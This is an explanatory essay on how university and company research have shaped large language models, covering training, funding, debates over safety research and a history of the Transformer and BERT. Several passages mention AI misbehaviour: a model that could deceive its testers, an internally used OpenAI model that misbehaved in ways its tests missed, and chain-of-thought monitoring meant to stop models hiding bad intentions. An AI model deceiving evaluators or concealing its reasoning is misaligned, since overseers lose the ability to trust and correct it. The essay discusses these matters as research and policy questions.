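# How academic research and industrial deployment have shaped each other in the development of large language models

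## What moves between universities and companies

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, then usually trained further to follow instructions or to act as an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Universities and companies both supplied the ideas behind them, and each still changes the other's work. Companies have built methods from papers into their products, and researchers now study those products, use them as tools and test new methods on them. This exchange is important for safety research, which aims to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems, because the companies that sell the models also control much of what anyone else can learn about them.

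### Building a model

Developers start by collecting text, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful material and decide how much of each kind of text to keep. The model then goes through pre-training, the first and largest stage of learning. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, and an algorithm reduces its errors by adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network, also called weights). For leading systems, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

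Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on examples of good answers. In preference training, they show it pairs of answers and train it to prefer the better one. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs, using rewards which can come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Developers alternate these methods with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, web search or a filter for harmful requests, and deploy it to customers or the public. If only the developer's own staff use it, this is called internal deployment. After launch, developers monitor how people use the system and update it.

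*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of one such build, a model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. Pre-training on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 45 days, first on 512 chips and then on 1,024. Extra training on selected mathematics, code and question-answering text took a day and a half, training on long documents about a day, and post-training nine days. The whole run lasted about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding the research needed to work out the training recipe. Developing a leading commercial system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

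A university group can contribute at any of these points, for example by publishing a better way to clean data, a cheaper network design, a new form of preference training, a harder test, or a trick that gets a deployed chatbot to give forbidden answers. Anyone with an internet connection can probe a chatbot, but very few universities have the resources to check a claim about pre-training at commercial scale. Small trial runs only partly solve this. The Olmo team based many of its decisions on small models and found that their scores on standard tests were often no better than chance, or differed from one another by less than the noise. So the team pooled related tasks, devised substitute measures and dropped some of the noisiest tests.

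### Who takes part

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models at any given time. Most of their models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through a product or a programming interface (API). Open-weight developers let anyone download the trained parameters, though many withhold the data and training code. Google sells access to its closed Gemini models and gives away the smaller, open-weight Gemma models. Nonprofits like the Allen Institute for AI often release all three: parameters, data and training code. Universities train smaller models and study those built by others, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models and do their own research. An outside researcher is anyone who studies a model without working for its developer.

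The labels "academic" and "industrial" fit organisations better than they fit people or papers. Many of the Olmo 3 authors list both the Allen Institute and a university, most often the University of Washington. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) classified 58,687 papers on language processing by author affiliation and found at least one company author on 27.65% of them. Only 2.68% of all the papers had company authors alone, so about nine in ten of the papers with a company author also listed a university or other non-company affiliation. The count leaves out work that companies never publish. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), based on interviews with twelve researchers from universities and companies, calls the distinction "somewhat crude" because laboratories vary so much within each kind. The labels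 still show who pays the salaries and who controls access, but they are a poor guide to who had an idea.

### Six things that travel

Papers are the most visible channel. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

Code conveys more than a paper can because the recipient can run it. *OpenLanguageModel* (2026) describes a free library for teaching students to train small language models. The library brings a company's tool into the classroom because it is built on PyTorch, a programming framework that originated in Facebook's AI laboratory.

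With a model's weights, researchers can study its internals as well as its answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models from four developers, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with their finished versions to see what post-training changed. For three of the six, the researchers could follow the change stage by stage because the Allen Institute and the Swiss project Apertus had also released checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Companies can be this open too. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies the checkpoints, data mixtures and code of a model trained entirely on AMD's chips, and the release also demonstrates what those chips can do.

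Academic and industrial researchers can compare their models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Allen Institute's best 32-billion-parameter model scored 78.1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size scored 70.9. Alibaba's model led by 67.3 to 57.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

People who move between universities and companies bring knowledge that nobody has written down. *Information Technology Innovation* (2020), a study by the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, describes training students as the most common form of technology transfer, citing among its examples Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who went from graduate study to founding Google. Professors also take temporary posts in companies and return with new problems to work on. Patents, which dominate discussion of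 university spin-offs in biology, matter much less in computer science, according to Work.

The last channel is money and access to computing. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* warns of corporate dominance, and its own disclosure lists Microsoft, IBM and Accenture among the funders of MIT's FutureTech project, along with the US National Science Foundation. Public computing often falls short of what academics need. For example, the essay reports that Canada's national platform could meet only 20% of academic demand in recent years for the chips that train these models.

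### From a pipeline to a loop

In a familiar account, movement between universities and companies goes one way, with universities discovering things and firms applying them. Stokes's *Completing the Bush Model* traces this account to *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 plan for peacetime science by Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research. Bush held that scientists do basic research without thought of practical ends, and that such research sets the pace of technological improvement. This gave scientists a political argument for receiving public money without public control.

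Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), rejected this "linear model". It omits feedback from users, which they considered essential because nobody gets a design right the first time. It also puts research at the start, where it seldom belongs. An engineer who wants a cleaner carburettor first checks whether a suitable device exists, then asks colleagues, reads the literature and consults experts, and commissions research only if all of that fails. Their replacement, the chain-linked model, runs from design through testing and production to the market, with feedback loops between the steps. Engineers draw on science at any step where they get stuck, and technology in turn supplies science with instruments and problems.

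They also pointed out that people built and steadily improved the bicycle without an acceptable theory of why a bicycle with a rider stays up. Similarly, developers sell language models and improve them every few months, though the models' inner workings remain poorly understood.

Stokes objected to placing research on a single line from "basic" to "applied". He asked whether research seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether a practical use inspires it. Niels Bohr's work on the atom sought understanding without a practical use in mind, while Thomas Edison's work on lighting pursued a practical use without seeking fundamental understanding. Louis Pasteur did both, founding microbiology while trying to stop milk spoiling and animals dying. Stokes called this third kind use-inspired basic research. He added that science increasingly explains things that exist only because someone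 manufactured them, as when Irving Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for work that began with the surfaces of General Electric's electronic components. Much research on language models also explains manufactured things, and researchers could not study how chatbots mislead their users until chatbots existed.

Since 1995, the National Academies have charted how ideas move between university research, company research and products. The chart is nicknamed "tire tracks" for its parallel bands, one for each of the three, and arrows between the bands run in both directions. Elizabeth Mynatt, who co-chaired the 2020 edition, said in the Communications of the ACM interview *Federal Funding of Academic Research* that it drew on more than 800 documented examples of such exchanges. These examples are good evidence that ideas move in both directions, but weaker evidence of how often research proves useful, because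 a committee picked them and the chart was meant from the start to persuade Congress that the industry depends on public funding.

*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared the methods, tools, datasets, wording and citations in language research papers from universities and companies between 2000 and 2022. The two groups of papers grew more alike, especially after big technical changes, and citations between them became more balanced. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang warn that too much closeness could lock a field into one line of development.

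The Brookings essay goes further, arguing that basic research and commercialisation overlap so much in AI that universities are unlikely to specialise in the first and firms in the second, as they can in most technologies. It also argues that companies will continue to have an outsize influence on both. Its example is the Transformer, a product of basic research that went into commercial models almost at once. One example doesn't establish a general rule, but economics offers some support. The National Academies explain that firms underinvest in fundamental research because rivals can use the results too. If a result turns into a product within months, the firm that found it has a head start, which gives it more reason both to pay for such research and to keep the result to itself.

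### What "speeds up" and "distorts" would mean

The cycle between academic research and industrial deployment speeds research up if it shortens the time from a finding to its use. For a method, this is the time from publication to documented use in training, testing or running a deployed model, and for a safety problem, it is the time from discovery to the developer acting on it. Earlier research gives a rough baseline. The National Academies found that an early insight can take decades to become a successful product, and work on simple artificial neurons in the 1960s led to deep learning only in the 2010s. A short interval alone doesn't show that the cycle helped, since the company might have found the same thing on its own, and there is no benefit in a bad method spreading quickly.

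The cycle distorts research if it shifts topics, methods or published results in ways that the risks do not justify. The main difficulty is judging whether the risks justify a shift. For example, a surge of papers about chatbots is not a distortion if hundreds of millions of people have started using them. A conflict of interest also does not prove anything by itself, as Bosten and Kleinberg stress about their own figures.

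*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can bury internal findings, publish only the flattering ones, choose study designs that favour a result, fund researchers whose views already suit them, and restrict outsiders' access to data. None of this requires fraud, and the funded researchers may be sincere. Most of the paper's cases come from social media. In one, people who left Meta's platform during the 2020 US election cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, and the researchers, some of whom worked for Meta, called the result not significant after a strict statistical correction. Meta had used a much looser threshold in a study of its products' benefits to well-being. The contrast suggests bias, but one such pair isn't enough to show it, because a study that tests many outcomes at once should use a stricter standard.

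Research methods can shift without anyone intending it. In *A New Alchemy*, Raffel (2023) observed that researchers had begun to treat a model's design as fixed, avoid retraining it for particular tasks and ignore the cost of running it. He suggested that some of these habits arose because many of the best models were available only through APIs. Raffel and colleagues had argued in an earlier paper that retraining a model for a task was cheaper and worked better than putting examples in the prompt, but most people kept prompting. Whether this reliance on prompting distorts research depends on the question a researcher is asking. Prompting tests a model in the form the public uses, which is appropriate for studying many harms, but it is a poor way to find out why the model behaves as it does.

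## Four views of the arrangement

Whether the exchange between universities and companies speeds up safety research or distorts it depends partly on facts and partly on what universities are for. Four views come up repeatedly. Some people think each side speeds up the other. Others think the important work has moved inside companies, and others that company money, data and hiring are narrowing what anyone studies. A few academics object that much of this debate judges universities by their use to companies, which they argue nobody should do.

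The four views overlap, and one person can hold several. Nearly everyone who argues about the arrangement has a stake in it. Companies want to keep building models, and academics want computing power and students.

### Each side speeds up the other

The most optimistic view is that universities supply new ideas while companies supply scale and real users. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this view on AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020, sorted by whether their authors worked at universities, companies or both. Company-only papers from 2015 were about 74% more likely than university-only papers to be in the top tenth for citations five years later. University teams did better on novelty, measured by how unusual a combination of earlier work each paper cited. In 2020 the median university paper scored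 2.8 times as high as the median company paper. Both advantages remained after adjustment for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige, and the study calls the two contributions "nearly irreplaceable".

Neither measure is ideal. An unusual list of references can come from a new idea or a confused one, and a company paper may collect citations because thousands of people use the model it describes. Some of the other findings weaken the optimists' case. Joint teams of academics and company researchers had the most citations, but that lead disappeared once the analysis controlled for team size and field, and working with academics did not make company research more novel. These findings support having both kinds of organisation more than they support collaboration between them. Company teams also cited other companies disproportionately, while academics cited both more evenly, so ideas may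 flow less freely into companies than out of them.

The case for learning from real use comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety", because releasing a model shows how people misuse it and where it fails, and gives society time to adapt. This argument depends on how the company expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at any cognitive task, to arrive. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with AGI as one point along the way, so each model is the best available guide to the next. It once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, developers could learn little from current models about the one that mattered, and the sensible preparation was to practise by treating current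 models with more caution than they strictly needed. OpenAI gives this as its reason for initially withholding GPT-2, an early language model.

OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* had made the same case earlier, asking for a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It added that a gradual transition lets people work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. For safety research, this means studying the strongest systems in use and turning each failure into a new test or safeguard. Academics serve as reviewers, grant recipients and suppliers of tests.

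The argument depends on later systems failing in much the same ways as earlier ones. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the main reason to doubt this, which is that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI. A model that can't yet deceive its testers will pass the same tests as an honest one. OpenAI concedes part of this, describing lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive.

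The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, goes further in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, arguing that if there is a decent chance of extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid it. MIRI also objects that OpenAI treats evidence gathered by companies like itself as the only kind that counts. This is an overstatement, since OpenAI also wants to test for dangerous behaviour in secure settings before it appears in the world. But learning from deployment requires someone to deploy first, and nobody could learn from a mistake that caused human extinction.

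Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history. He argued that the company's new statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, starting with the smallest version, which looks much like cautious iterative deployment.

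OpenAI has since applied the idea more narrowly. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited use by the company's own staff of a model that can work alone for long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and restored limited access. It concluded that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment. That seems fair, though all the real use was internal. A company can fix problems quickly this way, but outside researchers can't take part until it publishes an account.

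By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had argued in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no company had made enough progress on monitoring or on alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers agreed on shared safety standards. This is compatible with the older argument in OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* that studying safety empirically could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down.

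Anthropic's case in 2023 rested more on research than on public use. In an essay, the company argued that science and engineering rarely advance quickly without close contact with the thing under study, and that small models are a poor substitute for large ones. Some dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps supervise its own training against written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change with model size. Anthropic expected that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models would produce compelling evidence of the danger. The company acknowledged that safety-minded research at the frontier could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but put safety research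 ahead of public release, and it deployed the model once the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had shrunk.

Three and a half years later, Anthropic's chief executive concluded that this kind of care was no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He had previously called it untenable to stop the technology or even slow it substantially, partly because authoritarian countries would carry on. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps by Anthropic. Under this plan, safety researchers would still work on the strongest models but would have longer with each one.

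In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

### The important work has moved inside companies

A less cheerful view emphasizes computing power. According to Pachocki, OpenAI became convinced around 2017 that progress comes mainly from scale, so it sought far more computing than it had planned for and concentrated on a few methods that could use it. Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling, and writes that meaningful algorithmic progress "tends to correlate with access to compute". If more computing causes the discoveries, universities lack the field's main research tool, and talent alone won't make up for it. But the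 correlation could also arise because the companies that buy the most chips hire a great many researchers, some of whom might have had the same ideas elsewhere.

The next step in the argument is that small-scale results often fail at large scale. A technique that helps a small model learn from limited data may not help a large model that has plenty. Only someone who can afford the large run finds out, and that person usually works for a company with little reason to publish the result. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. An outside researcher therefore can't be sure which problems companies have already solved, and might spend a year improving a technique that developers dropped long ago.

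In a footnote to its 2023 essay, Anthropic says that API access is not enough for effective safety research on large models, and gives this as a reason for developing its own systems. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network is computing, needs the model's weights, and experiments on how training shapes behaviour require retraining the model.

OpenAI's reasoning models illustrate what outsiders can miss. These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and Pachocki describes monitoring it as the company's primary bet for checking how its models behave. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish a model for what its chain of thought contains, so that training gives it no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. The company also hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning product. Pachocki says this was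 mainly to protect the text from pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to stop others from training their own models on it. Hiding it is a reasonable safety measure, but it also means that only the developer can use one of the best tools for studying the model. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this tool less and less, which is hard for outsiders to check.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay on whether to join a frontier developer, lists kinds of safety research that benefit from being done inside one. These are testing a model's dangerous abilities, and the safeguards against them, under the developer's own safety policy; building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a dangerous trait in order to study it; and working out how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. The essay adds that interpretability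 seems to need more and more computing power. Pachocki gives another reason to do safety work where models are being built, which is that OpenAI's concrete advances in alignment and monitoring have been closely tied to general progress. For example, researchers could monitor a chain of thought only after models had learned to reason in one.

Some researchers have acted on this view. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers describes turning down every academic offer, partly because OpenAI seemed the best place to pursue the work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* observes that companies, along with nonprofits that are richer and quicker than universities, do a growing share of safety research. The article calls this shift perhaps inevitable but not necessarily good. The shift may also reinforce itself, because each researcher who leaves for a company moves a little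 more of the important work there.

Open-weight models weaken the argument about access. Outsiders can inspect and retrain them, and so can do most of the kinds of work Anthropic's footnote mentions. But the results may still not apply to stronger closed models, which may have been trained quite differently.

Safety research inside companies may do more for their products than for safety. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues to build them. It also argues that safety researchers are unlikely to keep up while other engineers make models more complex and connect them to more of the world.

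Anthropic is more hopeful about the same entanglement. It argues that training on human feedback was real safety research even though it made money, because later safety methods built on it and because commercial value encourages developers to invest in safety. Both accounts could be true, since training on human feedback could make models safer to use and also bring the next, riskier ones sooner.

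### Company money, data and hiring narrow research

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in the journal *Science* in 2023 that industry had come to dominate AI research. Eastwood sets out their reasoning in *Study*, an article from MIT's business school. Companies have more user data, computing power and money to hire, so they build the largest models and most of the leading benchmarks, and the benchmarks shape what everyone else works on. Ahmed expects young academics to follow industry's lead if industry's benchmarks win, "instead of thinking about things differently". Work that serves the public but earns little, such as research on public health or on whether models treat people fairly, could be neglected.

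Thompson is also concerned about who can audit companies' models. One way to check a model for fairness is to build another and compare them, but universities lack the resources to do this. Thompson also shares the Brookings essay's doubt that universities and companies can divide AI research between them, as they do in the drug industry. New features must be built on an existing model, which a company usually owns. Open-weight models have since given academics more to build on, but academics still depend on developers to release them.

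Ahmed and Thompson want academics to have the means to do work in the public interest, though they don't want a fixed share of research to take place in universities. Ahmed suggests an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. Thompson sees no reason to vilify companies for being good at research, since the public gets cheaper and better products from it.

Lower-ranked universities have lost more ground in AI research than the top ones. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They treated a 2012 image-recognition contest as a natural experiment, because the winners unexpectedly showed how well neural networks worked when trained on graphics chips, and computing power suddenly mattered much more. They compared AI conferences with a statistical stand-in built from other computer science conferences,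 which the change had barely affected. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than the comparison predicted, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer, and those between 301 and 500 published five fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute this at least partly to a "compute divide". The figures are good evidence about who takes part in AI research, but not about whether the papers became less honest or less useful.

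The harshest version of this view compares technology companies with the tobacco industry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, argues that both industries have used research funding to look socially responsible, to influence universities' events and decisions and the questions that individual scientists choose, and to find and promote academics who already sympathise with them. Even a sincere scientist can gain a larger laboratory and more prominence in policy debates because their opinions suit a company.

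The comparison has limits. Tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on a harm their own scientists had recognised, whereas several AI developers publicly warn that their products could be catastrophic and pay for research into how that could happen. Computer scientists also have good reasons to work with technology companies, which own many of the systems worth studying, while cancer researchers had no such need of tobacco companies. But a company can warn sincerely about one danger and still prefer that nobody look closely at another. The comparison shows that companies have the means and a motive to steer research, but finding out whether they do requires looking at what researchers study and publish.

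Hiring may matter more than grants. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) reported that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May to study AI's effect on jobs. Their research is meant for decision-makers in government and business, and some observers worry that corporate backing can distort how researchers approach such work. Tiku also described the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who announced a move to OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning the field's most prestigious award. This is excellent news to people who think safety research belongs inside companies, but people worried about independence see one fewer brilliant person who can criticise OpenAI from outside.

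The losses could also stop professors from bringing what they learn at companies back to their students. Zhang Yaqi reported in the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn that Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez expects most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there, because it is hard to give up that much computing power and return to students with very little equipment.

Some fear that academic safety researchers will drift towards problems that companies already want solved, such as stopping a chatbot from embarrassing its owner. They might neglect questions whose answers could cost a company money, such as whether it should have released a product.

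### Universities should not be judged by their use to companies

Colin Raffel, a machine learning researcher, regularly hears from academics, often students, who despair because someone in industry has told them their work is irrelevant. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel (2026) begins by conceding that methods do become more or less useful as models grow, and that many fail when reimplemented because seemingly trivial details can decide whether they work. Raffel would like papers to test new methods on more models and in more codebases, but doubts that the field can easily fix the problem.

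Even so, Raffel defends small-scale work. Most researchers and practitioners work at a fairly small scale, so a method that reliably helps there is useful to many people whether or not it helps at the frontier. He also argues that matching a result at lower cost is worth celebrating, and that tight budgets force people to be creative, which sometimes leads to methods that do work at scale.

Raffel's main objection is that people in industry who call academic research useless assume research is useful only if it improves a product or makes a company money. Raffel's laboratory has often aimed at the opposite. One of its programmes tried to enable scattered communities, rather than corporations, to build powerful models together. A former colleague at Google called this a remarkably appropriate academic project because it lay outside large companies' purview. More recently, Raffel has worked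 on the risks of AI, a subject where the research is "often directionally opposed to industry". Raffel adds that academics who do want to improve frontier models are free to try, but might consider whether they could do it better inside a company.

Some of these arguments apply to safety research better than others. An inexpensive method that helps only small models is still useful to the people who use them, but a safety finding that holds only for small models is worth much less if the gravest risks come from the largest ones. Raffel's point about purpose does not have this weakness. A company will rarely pay someone to show that its product is harmful, so an academic who shows this has done something valuable even if the company ignores it.

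In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) reach a similar position from law and philosophy. They define academic authority as the capacity to make knowledge credible, open to challenge and independent of concentrated power. They argue that universities cannot compete with companies at the technological frontier and shouldn't try. Universities should instead judge the quality of research, track where knowledge comes from and whether others can reproduce it, and act as a counterweight to private interests. But acting as a counterweight requires access that the companies control, and Chesterman and Loy observe that universities find it increasingly difficult to examine or reproduce companies' closed models.

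Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, write as academics at Stanford and the University of Texas who have watched friends and colleagues leave for AI companies. They call the result a "Silicon Tower", a concentration of expertise among people who use models months ahead of those available to the public. They fear that society will lose the expertise to govern what the companies build. People who stay at a university can advise a government without working for the company it wants to regulate, but they may know less about that company's newest systems than its own staff do. Independence is therefore not enough, and governments or companies would also have to give outsiders more access.

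### Where the views part on the facts

Evidence can't settle what universities are for. Raffel could lose every factual argument about academic influence on products and still be right that influence on products is the wrong test. Much of the remaining disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can at least narrow:

- Do university ideas still reach products? Liang and colleagues' division of labour needs them to. If developers now get nearly all their methods from their own staff, Pachocki's account of progress looks stronger, and academics who hope to improve frontier models have a good reason to leave.
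- Do findings on commercial models hold up? Outsiders usually study a closed product through its answers, and the developer can change or withdraw it. If their results still replicate and apply to later models, much safety research can go on outside companies. If they don't, Anthropic was right that API access isn't enough.
- Do shared benchmarks measure progress? Good ones let outsiders check a company's claims cheaply. If developers tune their models to the tests, the scores reveal less about the models, and academics who chase the same scores are following industry's lead, as Ahmed feared.
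- Do developers use safety findings? The argument for iterative deployment assumes that a company which discovers a failure will act on it. It matters just as much whether companies act when an outsider makes the discovery, especially if the fix is expensive or delays a launch.
- Do company interests bend the safety agenda? This is the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what researchers would have studied without the companies' money, models and jobs. Counts of the topics in safety papers can show where attention goes, but not whether the risks justify it.

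## How the Transformer was invented, deployed and made cheaper

The Transformer's history is a good test of whether university ideas reach products, because its papers record dates, affiliations and measurements. The work behind it began at a university and moved to Google. The Transformer later created new problems for university researchers to study, especially the cost of running large models for many people.

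### From Montreal to Google

Around 2000, the best language models were essentially tables of counts. A trigram model, for example, estimated the next word from how often it had followed the previous two in the training text. It could not represent that "cat" and "dog" are used in similar ways. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues proposed using a neural network instead. All four authors worked at the Université de Montréal.

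Bengio and colleagues' network turned each word into a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers, and learned those numbers while learning to predict the next word. Words with similar roles got similar vectors, so training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom also raised the probability of a sentence about a dog running in a room. They measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. On a varied collection of English texts, their best version averaged the network's predictions with a trigram model's and scored 252, against 312 for the best table of counts. Training on 14 million words of news took about three weeks on 40 processors and brought a smaller gain, from 117 to 109.

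By 2014, researchers were using pairs of neural networks to translate. One network compressed the sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and the other wrote the translation from that vector. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck. Bahdanau was at Jacobs University Bremen, and the other two were in Montreal. Their model kept a vector for every word of the original sentence and, before writing each word of the translation, took a weighted average of those vectors, a method called attention.

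Attention raised the model's score from 17.8 to 26.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the new model's performance did not drop on sentences of 50 words or more. Moses, a conventional system, scored higher, at 33.3. But the neural networks had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words. On sentences that used only those words, a version of the attention model trained for longer scored 36.2, compared with 35.6 for Moses.

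Google had a neural translation system ready for production two years later. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports about 60% fewer errors than the company's previous system on several popular language pairs. The new system took a lot of engineering, including splitting words into pieces to handle rare ones and using less precise numbers to make the model fast enough.

The best translation models of the time combined attention with recurrent networks, which process text one position at a time. Each step needs the result of the one before, so these networks make poor use of chips designed to do thousands of calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which uses attention without recurrence. All eight authors did the work at Google, although one listed the University of Toronto as an affiliation.

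The larger Transformer scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation after 3.5 days of training on one machine with eight chips. The best version of Google's earlier system had scored 26.3 using about eight times as much computation. A well-equipped university laboratory could have afforded that final training run, but perhaps not the experiments that led to it, since one author had tuned and tested "countless model variants".

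The project fits Stokes's concept of use-inspired basic research because the Google team tested a very general idea on a service the company already ran.

### How attention works

A Transformer represents each token as a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. An attention layer updates each token's vector using information from the others:

1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. All three are vectors.
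2. It compares one token's query with every token's key by taking the dot product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. This gives one score per pair of tokens.
3. It divides each score by the square root of the key's length, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and very large scores make training difficult.
4. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. Softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total.
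5. It averages the values using those weights, and this average is the layer's output for the token.

Suppose a token's scores against three others are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first token contributes most to the average. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with keys of length d<sub>k</sub>, the whole calculation is

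$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

A model that writes text must predict each token using only the tokens before it, so the layer sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Each layer also runs several copies of the calculation, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The original Transformer had eight heads per layer.

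Attention's heavy computation comes from the second step, which scores every pair of tokens. A text of n tokens needs n² scores per head, so 1,000 tokens need a million and 10,000 need 100 million. If each token's vector has d numbers, the work in an attention layer grows as n²d, while in a recurrent layer it grows as nd². Attention therefore takes less computation when n is smaller than d, which Vaswani and colleagues pointed out was usually true of the sentences in translation. It is not true of a long report or a large body of code, for which attention takes more computation than a recurrent layer.

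### BERT in Search and in the laboratory

In 2018, two companies turned the Transformer into a general-purpose language model. OpenAI's first GPT learned to predict each token from the ones before it, as the models behind chatbots still do. Google's BERT learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. It set records on eleven tasks, including question answering, with one small output layer added for each task (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018).

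A year later, BERT was in Google Search. Abril (2019), in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*, reported the launch on 25 October 2019, starting with English searches in the United States. Google wrote in *Understanding searches better than ever before* that it expected BERT to improve its handling of one in ten of those searches. For example, when someone asked whether a Brazilian travelling to the US needed a visa, the old system returned pages for Americans travelling to Brazil because it gave too little importance to the word "to". Some BERT models needed so much computing power that Google had to use its own specialised AI chips to serve search results for the first time.

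Google began using BERT in Search one year after publishing it. That was very quick, but the model didn't have to move between institutions, because Google had invented it, owned the search engine and made the chips.

University researchers, meanwhile, studied how BERT worked. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), written at the University of Copenhagen and the University of Massachusetts Lowell, surveyed more than 150 studies of the model. Some studies recovered much of a sentence's grammar from BERT's internal vectors. Others showed that BERT might be using little of it, since its predictions did not change when researchers shuffled the words or removed the subject and object. BERT could link houses with being large and with people walking into them, but it could not infer that a house is bigger than a person. In one test of identifying which words refer to the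 same thing, replacing the names changed 85% of its predictions.

Much of this work would now count as interpretability research. Researchers could start it before the product launch because Google had released BERT's code and parameters in 2018. One of the studies, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), appeared two months before the launch and found signs that BERT had more parameters than it needed.

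The expense of training also influenced how researchers studied the models. Rogers and colleagues attribute the large number of such studies partly to the models' size, which made it hard to retrain them with one component changed. Probing a finished model was cheaper but less conclusive, since different probes sometimes gave contradictory answers, and finding a pattern inside a model does not show that the model uses it.

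### FlashAttention

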